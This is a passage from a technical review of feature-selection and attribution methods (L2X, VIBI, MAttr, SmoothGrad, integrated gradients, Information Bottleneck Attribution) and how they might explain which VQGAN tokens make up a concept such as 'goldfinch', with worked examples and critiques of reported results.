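where $\mathcal{E}$ is the selector, $S$ the set it chooses and $Y$ the output of the model that we want to explain. There is no penalty on bits, because $k$ already limits the size.

L2X replaces the mutual information with the lower bound from the previous section. This bound requires a prediction of $Y$ from every possible set of features, so Chen and colleagues train one network for all sets, together with the selector, and replace the features left out with zeros. To pick $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ separate Gumbel-softmax vectors and takes the largest value at each position. It uses the soft values at a temperature of 0.1, without the straight-through step.

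During training, two of L2X's $k$ random draws can land on the same feature, so it keeps at most $k$ features. The shortfall grows as the selector becomes more certain. For $k = 20$ and 256 equally likely positions, the draws cover about 19 different positions on average. If the selector splits all the probability equally among the right 20 positions, the draws cover only about 13. After training, L2X keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features instead of sampling, so the set it reports can be noticeably larger than the sets it trained on.

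Chen and colleagues compared L2X with five other explanation methods on four synthetic problems, where they knew which of the ten input numbers mattered. One problem resembled the matching-codes example but used continuous numbers, two of which mattered only in combination. L2X did about as well on it as DeepLIFT and SHAP, two methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. L2X beat all five methods on two of the other problems, including one where the relevant inputs change from case to case. On the last problem, every method was close to perfect.

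The tests on real data did not compare L2X with other methods. For a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews, L2X picked ten words per review. The classifier gave the same answer on just over 90% of reviews when all the other words were blanked out. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. A different classifier gave the same answer on about 84 to 85% of reviews when given only the one sentence L2X picked. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, keeping 4 of 49 patches left 95.8% of the classifier's decisions unchanged.

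These numbers are encouraging, but every task had only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Naming one of 1,000 ImageNet classes is much harder. For the digits, there are only 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches from 49, so one could check L2X's search by trying them all on a few images and seeing how close its choice comes to the best.

There is also some doubt about which model L2X explains. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the second network is in effect a surrogate for the original model, and the selector learns from its predictions. The information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the surrogate gives the true probability of the answer for each set of kept features. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by testing the selected words on the original classifier, but that classifier was never trained on reviews with nearly all the words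 missing.

### VIBI: adding a compression term

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, added the missing penalty. VIBI keeps L2X's two networks, its Gumbel-softmax sampling and its fixed $k$, and maximizes

$$I(T; Y) - \beta\, I(X; T)$$

where $T$ is the input with everything outside the chosen set blanked out.

Bang and colleagues argue that a limit on $k$ can't prevent redundancy. Their example is a film review that a model classifies as positive. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" both have two words, and they say the penalty favours the second because the repeated pair shares more information with the review. This looks backwards, because a repeated word adds no information about the review. The repeated pair should therefore share *less* information with it, as with the copied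 tokens in the previous section. If the varied pair is better, it is because it carries more information about the sentiment, which the other term already rewards.

The penalty that VIBI computes is also different from the one in its objective. Bang and colleagues bound $I(X;T)$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_X\, D\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\big) + C$$

where $z$ is the pattern of kept positions, $r$ is a fixed reference and $C$ is a constant that training ignores. The first term measures how far the choice of positions departs from the reference. It doesn't count the information in the words themselves.

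Suppose a selector keeps the same 20 positions in every VQGAN picture, and the reference has the same preference. The first term is then zero, although those tokens could hold up to 199 bits, so the constant has to account for all of that information. The summed penalty in the previous section counts the information in the tokens but leaves out the information in their positions. A selector that chooses positions separately for each picture would need both penalties to account for all the information that gets through.

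Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on three datasets against L2X, SHAP, a smoothed saliency map and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input. On IMDB, they explained a sentiment classifier that was 87% accurate, and their published examples use five words per review. For a negative review that the classifier took for positive, VIBI picked out positive words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". These words plausibly explain the mistake, but they may not have caused it.

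They tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0 to 100 and kept the one with the best fidelity on validation data. Fidelity here means how closely the second network imitates the original model. A high score therefore shows that the second network works from the selected words, but not that the original model does. $\beta$ is only a tuning parameter here, and the user still sets the size of the explanation with $k$.

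### A fixed number or a price per bit

A fixed $k$ is easy to understand and check, and it gives every picture an explanation of the same size. It also finds sets that a constant penalty can miss, such as the single token in the earlier example with four bird species.

With a fixed $k$, the selector must keep $k$ tokens even when fewer would do. In the four-token example with $k = 2$, one perfect token already gives the full bit about the goldfinch. The second token can be the other bird token, the thistle or the unrelated coin flip without changing the score. A user who sees the coin flip in the result can't tell that it was kept only to reach two tokens. A penalty on bits would make the selector leave out the second token. If the selector chooses separately for each picture, the penalty would also allow sets of different sizes for a bird that fills the frame and a small one in the distance.

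The penalty weight $\beta$ is hard to set, however. Suppose 20 tokens identify an ImageNet class perfectly and each carries the maximum 9.93 bits. Together they provide 9.97 bits about the class and the penalty is $199\beta$, so keeping them is better than keeping nothing only if $\beta$ is below about 0.05. For the full grid, the threshold is about 0.004. Schulz and colleagues had a similar problem because their information term adds up every value in a network layer and is several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. They express $\beta$ relative to $N$, the number of values in the layer. At $1000/N$, the bottleneck removed everything and the probability of the correct class fell to zero, while $0.1/N$ and $1/N$ gave similar heatmaps.

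To find 20 tokens in a goldfinch picture, it seems sensible to limit the number directly and then test whether each token is needed. Repeating this for 5, 10 and 50 tokens would normally require a separate search for each size.

### One ranking for every size

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one ranking to cover all the sizes. Their method, MAttr, gives each component $i$ of a model a score $s_i$. At every training step it draws a size $k$ at random and turns the scores into mask weights:

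$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is the shift that makes the weights add up to $k$. Three components with scores of 2, 0 and −1 get weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 when $k$ is 1, and 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 when $k$ is 2. Every weight rises with $k$, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones.

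Each component's value is then a mixture, with weight $\alpha_i$ on what it would normally compute and the rest on its value for a contrasting input. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss over all sizes:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\sigma(s + c_k)\big)\big]$$

There is no price on bits and no Gumbel noise.

Arora and colleagues evaluated MAttr on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. The benchmark has 12 combinations of model and task, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. When the parts were connections between components, MAttr scored 5.6 on the secret test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

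The score is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, divided by the full model's preference and averaged over different set sizes. A set that reproduced the full model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the preference is 5.6 times as strong with only the selected connections as in the full model. The score is useful for finding parts that promote an answer, but a high score doesn't mean that those parts preserve the full model's output.

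Arora and colleagues recognize that this score is unbounded and gives little weight to small sets, so they added a measure called compactness. It tracks how often the right answer still scores highest, and gives small sets more weight. On the validation data for connections, MAttr averaged 0.83, below the 0.94 of Expected Gradients, which only averages gradients. Drawing small values of $k$ more often raised MAttr above 0.9. For whole components, MAttr was slightly ahead, at 0.48 to 0.46. So its large lead on the main score doesn't carry over to finding small sets that keep the right answer.

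The same experiments tested the alternatives to MAttr's soft mask. With whole components, a hard choice in the forward pass lowered the average main score from 2.06 to 1.96, and adding Gumbel noise to the hard choice lowered the score further on all 12 combinations of model and task. With connections, the hard choice scored slightly higher than the soft mask, at 6.88 against 6.59. A cruder straight-through method scored only 0.25 on two of the 12 combinations, and Gumbel noise raised those scores to 1.45 and 1.19. Neither the soft mask nor the hard choice scored higher in both settings, so a token selector should probably be tested with each.

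Nesting could also rule out the best set at some sizes. In the earlier example, two codes show a goldfinch only when they match. If a thistle token worth 0.278 bits is added, the best single token is the thistle but the best pair is the two matching codes, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. This may be a small problem in language models. Arora and colleagues trained two other mask methods separately at many sizes and found that, on average, 97% of a smaller set also appeared in the larger one for one method and 90% for the other. Image tokens might behave differently.

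Arora and colleagues also tried MAttr on a single photograph of a dog and a cat. The model was a vision transformer, an image classifier that cuts the photograph into 196 patches. It gave a slightly higher raw score to "basenji", a breed of dog (8.14), than to "Siamese cat" (7.59). MAttr learned which patches supported the dog label and replaced the others with blocks of their average colour. Training took about 30 seconds.

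The patches on the dog's face and paws scored highest, and those on the cat's face and ears scored lowest. Keeping 2% of the patches, three or four, was enough to make basenji the top class. Of the methods Arora and colleagues compared, MAttr got the highest score, 5.2. This is again well above 1, partly because hiding the cat makes the classifier much more confident in the dog than the whole photograph does. But MAttr had trained on the same photograph and the same contrast between dog and cat, and Arora and colleagues conclude only that the algorithm transfers to vision transformers.

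### What an image generator would need

None of these experiments selected tokens from a generated picture. L2X and VIBI explained classifiers, and MAttr's main results are for language models. The search methods could be applied to image generators, but several choices would have to change.

Unlike a classifier, a generator doesn't have a short output to preserve. With few changes, we could run L2X on the extractor's token grids, but that would only explain the extractor, not which tokens make the decoded picture look like a goldfinch. For that, the model we explain has to include the decoder and an image classifier after it. Every training step then decodes a picture and passes a gradient back through both networks.

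The removed tokens also have to be replaced with something. L2X sets missing words to zero, but a vector of zeros may not be in the codebook. Real codes would be safer, either drawn at their usual frequencies or taken from a picture of another class, much as MAttr takes values from a contrasting input. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax suits this approach because it gives the decoder a real code at every position.

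A separate difficulty arises if we replace tokens while the predictor is still generating, because a gradient would then have to pass through up to 255 further random draws. L2X and VIBI don't deal with this, but MAttr can avoid it with reinforcement learning. In an experiment on a language model's weights, Arora and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt with the mask in place, rated them, and adjusted the ranking to make the better-rated answers more likely. For an image generator, the rating could be an image classifier's confidence that the finished picture shows a goldfinch.

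Finally, ranking across pictures needs units that mean the same thing in every picture. MAttr can learn one score per attention head over a whole dataset because a given head plays a comparable role each time. But the same grid position might hold a wing in one picture and sky in another. We can still rank the 256 tokens of a single picture, as Arora and colleagues ranked 196 patches. Across many pictures of goldfinches, it makes more sense to rank codes, and VQGAN would need only 973 scores, one for each code it uses.

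## How does a bottleneck differ from a saliency map?

Fitting a mask to a single picture can take 100 runs of the model, and training a selector takes far more. A saliency map needs only one forward and one backward pass. It scores every input at once by the size of its gradient, which is how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. A bottleneck instead measures how much of the output remains after the information in an input is removed. The two measures differ most clearly when a network is very sure of its answer.

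### Gradient saliency

A classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest one. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the map for class $c$ as the derivative of its score:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

For a photograph, the gradient has one number per colour channel of each pixel. On ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones, possibly because the sign depends on the surroundings. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background would have a positive one.

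In a VQGAN token grid, the input at each position is a codebook vector of 256 numbers. The gradient there is also a vector, and its length can serve as the token's saliency score. But a token can only switch to another code, so it can't change slightly. If the gradient is $g$, replacing the vector $a$ with $b$ should change the output by roughly $g \cdot (b-a)$, but this estimate is good only if the output is nearly linear between $a$ and $b$.

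Even then, one saliency score covers swaps with very different effects. In the toy codebook with entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), suppose the token is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 3). The saliency score is 3, but a swap to (0, 0) should change nothing, while a swap to (0, 2) should raise the output by 6.

### Saturation

Consider an extractor that looks at two tokens, one on the goldfinch's wing and one on its head. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be 1 when the tokens are present and 0 when we have replaced them with something uninformative. The extractor's probability of "goldfinch" is

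$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(8(t_1+t_2)-4\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

| Tokens present | Probability of "goldfinch" | Gradient for each token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| one | 0.982 | 0.14 |
| both | 0.999994 | 0.00005 |

With both tokens in place, the gradients are almost zero, yet removing both tokens lowers the probability from near certainty to less than 2%. The gradients are small because the output is saturated, meaning it has levelled off and a small change in the input barely changes it.

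The gradients still rank the tokens by weight here. Each gradient equals the token's weight times $p(1-p)$, a factor that is tiny but the same for every token. If we add a thistle token with a weight of 1, the wing and the head, which each have a weight of 8, still score eight times as high as the thistle. Differentiating the number inside the sigmoid instead removes the factor and gives 8, 8 and 1.

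Comparisons between pictures are less reliable. The wing token's gradient is nearly 2,900 times as large in a picture where the head token is missing as in one where both are present. If we ranked codes by averaging these gradients over many pictures, the pictures that were difficult for the extractor would dominate the ranking.

Saturation inside the network can also change the ranking within one picture, because it can flatten the response to one token and not to another. Suppose the wing token feeds a hidden unit

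$$h = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2t_1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the final score is $8h + t_3$, with $t_3$ for the thistle. When both tokens are present, $h$ is 1 and stays at 1 if $t_1$ falls a little. The gradient is therefore 0 for the wing and 1 for the thistle. But removing the wing lowers the score from 9 to 1, and removing the thistle lowers it only to 8. The map has the order upside down, and there is no final sigmoid to blame.

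### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps tend to look noisy, with high scores at scattered pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates over very short distances. They shifted a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, and the derivatives at one pixel changed considerably along the way, although the classifier kept giving the right answer. SmoothGrad therefore averages the map over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

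$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The maps generally looked best with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found them consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps.

They made this comparison by eye because there was no correct answer to check against. A tidier map isn't necessarily more accurate, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the classifier's decision.

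Averaging also does little to correct for saturation unless the noise reaches the steep part of the curve. In the two-token extractor, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the average gradient from 0.00005 to only about 0.0006.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by following the output all the way from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line between the two:

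$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the two-token extractor, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the steep part of the curve about a quarter of the way along. Each token scores 0.491, and together they account for the whole rise in probability from 0.018 to 0.999994. In the example with the hidden unit, the wing scores 8 and the thistle 1, which is the right order. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They report that 20 to 300 gradient steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

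The scores depend heavily on the baseline. An input that equals its baseline scores zero even if it affects the output, so a black ball gets no score when the baseline is a black image. With tokens, we might take the baseline from a picture of a tench, and then any position where the picture being explained has the same code as the tench picture would score zero. The path between two different codes also passes through vectors that aren't in the codebook.

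Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any such score should have. They argued that, of all paths from the baseline, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of properties that single out the method within a class of methods.

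A saliency score of zero doesn't mean that we can remove the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it gets the entire score of 1 and $x_2$ gets nothing. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. Another method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

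### The same two tokens under a bottleneck

Suppose keeping a token in the two-token extractor adds one bit to the penalty, and the target is the answer "goldfinch". The loss is then the extractor's surprise at that answer plus $\beta$ for each token kept:

| Tokens kept | Surprise at "goldfinch" (bits) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| one | 0.026 | $0.026 + \beta$ |
| both | 0.00001 | $0.00001 + 2\beta$ |

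For any $\beta$ between about 0.026 and 5.77, the bottleneck's best solution is to keep one token and discard the other. The gradient gives both tokens a score of almost zero, and integrated gradients gives both 0.491.

These results are all correct. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change, which is zero here. Integrated gradients divides the credit for the answer. The bottleneck finds what is enough to keep the answer, and the second token is redundant for that purpose. Integrated gradients is the better choice here for learning which parts of the bird the extractor responds to, while the bottleneck is better for finding a small set of tokens.

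### Information Bottleneck Attribution

Schulz and colleagues' method, Information Bottleneck Attribution or IBA, turns a bottleneck into a heatmap for an existing classifier. It leaves the classifier's weights alone and adds noise at one layer inside it. If $R$ is the layer's output for a photograph, the rest of the network receives

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

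Every value in the layer has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the value passes through unchanged, and at 0 noise replaces it entirely. The noise matches each feature's usual mean and variance, so later layers receive numbers in the range they normally receive.

The method chooses the values of $\lambda$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I, \qquad \mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}_R\, D\big(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)$$

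$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on the target class. $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the earlier upper bound on information, with a reference distribution $Q$ that has the same mean and variance as the noise and under which all values are independent.

Because both distributions are normal, we can work out the cost of each value directly. If a value of $R$ lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, letting it through at strength $\lambda$ costs

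$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2} - \ln(1-\lambda)\right] \text{ bits}$$

A value two standard deviations above the mean contributes 0.04 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$, 1.18 bits at 0.5 and 4.95 bits at 0.9. A value at the mean contributes only 0.46 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$. The heatmap is the sum of these contributions over all features at each location, resized to match the photograph. In one picture of monkeys, the faces reach 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none.

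Schulz and colleagues present the common unit as an advantage because it allows comparisons between regions, pictures and models. But the bits measure how much information the bottleneck lets through, not how much a region changes the output. If the classifier relies on two regions equally, the one whose activations are more unusual can get the higher score.

#### Fitting the mask or predicting it

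The per-sample version fits a new mask to each photograph and blurs the mask slightly during fitting. Without the blur, the mask can form a grid pattern because some layers skip part of their input.

The readout version trains a second, small network to predict the mask. The classifier first runs without noise, and the readout network uses the outputs of several classifier layers to predict $\lambda$ at each location. The classifier then runs again with the bottleneck in place. Training uses the whole ImageNet training set, but afterwards the mask for a new photograph can be predicted without fitting.

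The versions also differ in whether they use the target class. The per-sample mask does, which breaks the earlier rule that $Z$ must not depend on $Y$. ResNet-50, one of the classifiers that Schulz and colleagues tested, normally classifies 76.0% of images correctly. With per-sample masks at the $\beta$ they prefer, its accuracy rises to 98.4%, because the masks hide the evidence that led it to other answers. The readout network isn't given the correct class of a new photograph, and its masks lower the accuracy to 66.0%. So a per-sample heatmap shows which regions are enough to support the target class, even for a photograph that the classifier got wrong.

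#### What a score of zero guarantees

If a bottleneck scores a region exactly zero, the classifier can reach its decision without that region, although it may still use it when there is no noise. Neither gradient saliency nor integrated gradients gives this guarantee. The saturated wing token and the second input of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ both score zero, but removing either changes the output drastically.

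A high score doesn't prove that the classifier needs a region, because another region might be able to replace it. Schulz and colleagues warn that when a photograph contains several copies of an object, the per-sample version may discard some of the evidence, much as the two-token bottleneck discarded the wing or the head. The heatmap can also vary slightly from run to run because fitting involves random noise.

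In practice, scores approach zero but don't reach it. The guarantee also applies to locations in the chosen layer, not to pixels. Schulz and colleagues insert the bottleneck partway through ResNet-50, where each location already mixes information from the surrounding pixels, so a low score doesn't prove that the pixels at that position are unnecessary. In an image generator, we could put the bottleneck on the tokens themselves, so that a score of zero would apply to a token.

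#### Results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA in 2020 on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks then commonly used to test heatmaps. In their degradation test, they covered tiles of the photograph in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's confidence. Their bounding-box test measures what share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box. They ran this test on 11,849 images in which the box covered less than a third of the picture.

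| Method | ResNet-50, degradation (8×8 tiles) | ResNet-50, bounding box | VGG-16, degradation (8×8 tiles) | VGG-16, bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Saliency map | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.326 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.399 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.419 |
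| IBA, per-sample | 0.572 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.437 |

GuidedGrad-CAM combines a coarse map from the last convolutional layer with a modified gradient that discards negative values. Its degradation scores were the closest to IBA's, and slightly higher on ResNet-50 with tiles 14 pixels wide (0.577 against 0.571).

The small leads on degradation deserve some suspicion, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for the best degradation score but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested. The bounding-box results are more impressive, because the lead is much bigger and the settings weren't tuned for that test. But the test measures whether a map finds the object, which may not be all the classifier uses. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their method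 also highlights the leaf. If the classifier does rely on the leaf, a good map should score worse on the bounding-box test.

To test whether the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, Schulz and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and measured how similar each heatmap stayed to the original (1 means no change). Randomizing the final layer alone lowered the similarity by about 0.4 for IBA and by more than 0.4 for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so IBA and these gradient methods all pass the test. Guided backpropagation, which supplies the modified gradient in GuidedGrad-CAM, gave similar heatmaps even after a large part of the network was random, so its heatmaps can't depend much on what the network learned.

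### Bottlenecks at several layers

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) extended IBA to language models and reported better results than integrated gradients and LIME on four datasets.

*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the heatmap for a vision transformer depends heavily on which layer contains the bottleneck. For a picture of a cannon, a bottleneck in the second layer highlighted the barrel, one in the fifth the top of the wheels, and one in the eighth the bottom of the wheels. The layer with the highest test score varied from picture to picture.

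Their method, CoIBA, puts a bottleneck in many layers at once and gives each image patch a single $\lambda$ that all of them share. A patch can therefore get a low score only if the network can do without it in every one of those layers. The objective is

$$\max_\lambda\; I(Z_L; Y) - \beta\, I(R_1; Z_1)$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_L$ are the outputs of the first and last bottlenecks and $R_1$ is the input to the first. Hong and colleagues justify penalizing only the first bottleneck by arguing that each one passes on no more information than the one before. This isn't true in general, since a later bottleneck can also pass on noise that an earlier one added. But the argument doesn't need it. Each bottleneck works from the output of the previous one, so nothing about $R_1$ can reach a later layer without getting through the first bottleneck.

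Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA on 6,000 ImageNet photographs by gradually deleting or inserting the pixels that CoIBA scored highly. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, average confidence after deletion was 13.0, compared with 17.2 for IBA (lower is better). After insertion it was 62.6, compared with 59.1 (higher is better). CoIBA had the best result on both measures for all ten transformers tested. Simply combining IBA maps from several layers also helped, but only on photographs that the classifier was already confident about.

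This problem may be less serious for token grids, because the decoder's input is an obvious place for the bottleneck. Next-scale generators are an exception, because the same part of the picture depends on tokens from several maps. Sharing one $\lambda$ across the maps for each part would show whether that part matters, but not at which scale.

### Removing the noise

Other work has tried to remove IBA's randomness and its dependence on $\beta$. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in models that combine images and text, traces this work from M2IB, which adapts IBA to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. CLIP has no class label to preserve, so M2IB uses CLIP's numerical summary of the caption as the target when explaining the image, and its summary of the image when explaining the caption.

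Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make four criticisms of such methods in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*. The noise makes results vary between runs, $\beta$ strongly affects the heatmap, the scores can't be negative, and the scores are only indirectly connected to the output. In a picture of a dog and a cat, for instance, M2IB highlighted the cat's face even when the caption was about the dog.

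Their replacement, NIB, multiplies all the values $z$ in a layer by the same number $\lambda$ and shrinks the noise towards zero. It then adds up the effect of each location $i$, over its features $c$, as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$A(z_i) = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\lambda z)}{\partial (\lambda z_{ic})}\, z_{ic}\, d\lambda$$

$F$ stands for the information about the target, but Zhu and colleagues replace it with CLIP's matching score. The formula is then integrated gradients, applied to a layer inside the network with a baseline of zero. NIB therefore has the advantages of integrated gradients, including scores that can be negative and that add up to the total change in the output.

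It also lacks the noise that made IBA a bottleneck. Multiplying the values by 0.5 removes no information, because doubling them restores the originals. Only $\lambda = 0$ removes information, and it removes all of it. The survey describes NIB's total score as provably equal to the information lost, but in the experiments the total is a change in matching score. The scores aren't in bits, and a score of zero no longer guarantees that CLIP can do without that location.

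NIB nevertheless did well in tests that keep only the features with high scores. In Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, CLIP's confidence fell by 0.90 with NIB's image explanations, compared with 1.16 for M2IB. With text explanations, it fell by 0.42 for NIB and 2.60 for M2IB. NIB was also about three times as fast. But RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, did slightly better than NIB on ImageNet at finding image regions whose removal increases confidence (54.0 compared with 53.1).

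Even without $\beta$, a user still has to choose other settings, including the number of steps used to approximate the integral and the layer. The text results got steadily worse as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 20. The fall in confidence grew from 0.21 to 0.47 on one set of captions, and it also grew on the other two datasets. More steps should approximate the integral more accurately, so this raises the question of whether the integral itself identifies the important words. On ImageNet, moving from layer 9 to layer 3 improved the image result from 0.90 to 0.69 but worsened the text result from 0.42 to 2.37.

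### Training with the bottleneck in place

Murphy objects to adding noise to a trained network because the network wasn't trained with that noise, so its response may not show how it normally works. Murphy instead trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes with bottlenecks in place from the start. The bottlenecks were on the attention heads, the only parts of the network that carry information from one image patch to another.

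The network reached 69.2% accuracy without attention, and an ordinary version reached 78.2%. The models with bottlenecks covered most of the range between those scores. About 1.4 bits for every ten patches was enough to gain one or two percentage points over the model without attention.

At the highest penalty, $\beta = 10$, only one of the 36 heads still transmitted a noticeable amount of information. That head seemed to mark patches in a repeated pattern. To check, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 and then 64 other places in the same image, and the head's signal moved further with each increase. A head that responded to repetition also appeared in training runs from two other random starting points.

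This experiment reveals more about how a network works than a heatmap does, since each signal is small enough to study and manipulate. But each value of $\beta$ requires training a separate model, and the results describe that model, not the original. Even with no penalty, adding the bottlenecks lowered accuracy by up to about one percentage point. Applying this approach to VQGAN would require retraining the generator, and the retrained one might use different tokens to make goldfinches.

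## How does CORTEX select tokens, and is it an information bottleneck?

CORTEX leaves the generator unchanged. Yang and colleagues train a separate classifier, the extractor, to predict the concept from the finished tokens, and use it in two ways. The sample-level method ranks the tokens of existing pictures by the extractor's gradients. The codebook-level method searches for codes that would make the extractor predict the concept. Neither method penalizes information, although Yang and colleagues present both as guided by the information bottleneck. The sample-level score is essentially SmoothGrad applied to tokens.

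### Training the extractor

VQGAN itself generates the one million training images, 1,000 for each ImageNet class. Yang and colleagues use another 300,000 images for validation and 50,000 for testing. For each image, they store the block of codebook vectors that the decoder receives. They prefer generated images to photographs because the generator chose the tokens in them.

The extractor takes this 256 × 16 × 16 block, $E$, and returns a probability for every class. Training runs for 80 passes through the data and minimizes cross-entropy, with the class that VQGAN was given as the right answer. Yang and colleagues tried three architectures, all of which name the right class for about half of the images:

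| Extractor | Main layers | Activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Eight convolutional layers of 512 filters, then three fully connected layers | ReLU |
| Residual | Six residual blocks that also reweight their channels, then two fully connected layers | ReLU |
| Transformer | Twelve layers with eight attention heads each | GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU |

All three train on complete grids only. None of them ever has to recognize a goldfinch from 20 tokens with the rest missing.

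### Scoring the tokens in a picture

For a concept $y$, the sample-level method applies SmoothGrad to $E$, averaging the gradient of the extractor's probability $f_y$ over noisy copies. The result, $S$, has 256 numbers at each position, one per channel. The token importance score of position $j$ is the largest of them in absolute value:

$$\mathrm{TIS}(j) = \max_{1\le k\le 256} |S(k,j)|$$

The $n$ highest-scoring tokens are the explanation of that picture. Yang and colleagues tried values of $n$ from 5 to 50.

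Taking the maximum ignores all but one channel. With two channels, a gradient of (4, 0) scores 4 and a gradient of (3, 3) scores 3, although the second is longer (4.24 against 4). The ranking also depends on the codebook's axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the gradients into (2.83, 2.83) and (0, 4.24), which reverses the ranking. If we adjusted the networks to match the rotation, every picture and prediction would stay the same. Ranking by the gradient's length would give the same order before and after the rotation.

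### From tokens to codes

To explain "goldfinch" in general, the method takes the top 20 tokens from each of the 1,000 goldfinch training images. It then counts how often each code appears among these tokens and keeps the $k$ most frequent codes. Yang and colleagues use $k = 100$ for ImageNet, which reduces the 20,000 selected tokens to 100 codes.

Yang and colleagues designed this to improve on listing the most frequent codes in goldfinch pictures, which tends to pick out background. But their count still favours common codes. Suppose a plain brown code occurs 5,000 times in the goldfinch pictures and reaches the top 20 a tenth of the time, while a wing code occurs 300 times and always reaches it. The brown code ranks higher, with a count of 500 against 300. Dividing each count by the number of times the code occurs would put the wing code first, though it would then take a minimum count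 to exclude very rare codes.

The lists must also overlap heavily. Each class's list has 100 codes and VQGAN uses only 973, so across 1,000 classes the average code in use would appear on about 103 lists. A code on the goldfinch list is therefore unlikely to be specific to goldfinches.

### Searching the whole codebook

The codebook-level method doesn't explain an existing picture. It uses a selection matrix $P$ with 256 rows, one for each position, and 16,384 columns, one for each code. In every row, a Gumbel-softmax draw picks one code, so the extractor always receives real codebook vectors. Gradient descent then adjusts $P$ to minimize

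$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -f_y(E) + \alpha\,\lVert E\rVert_2^2$$

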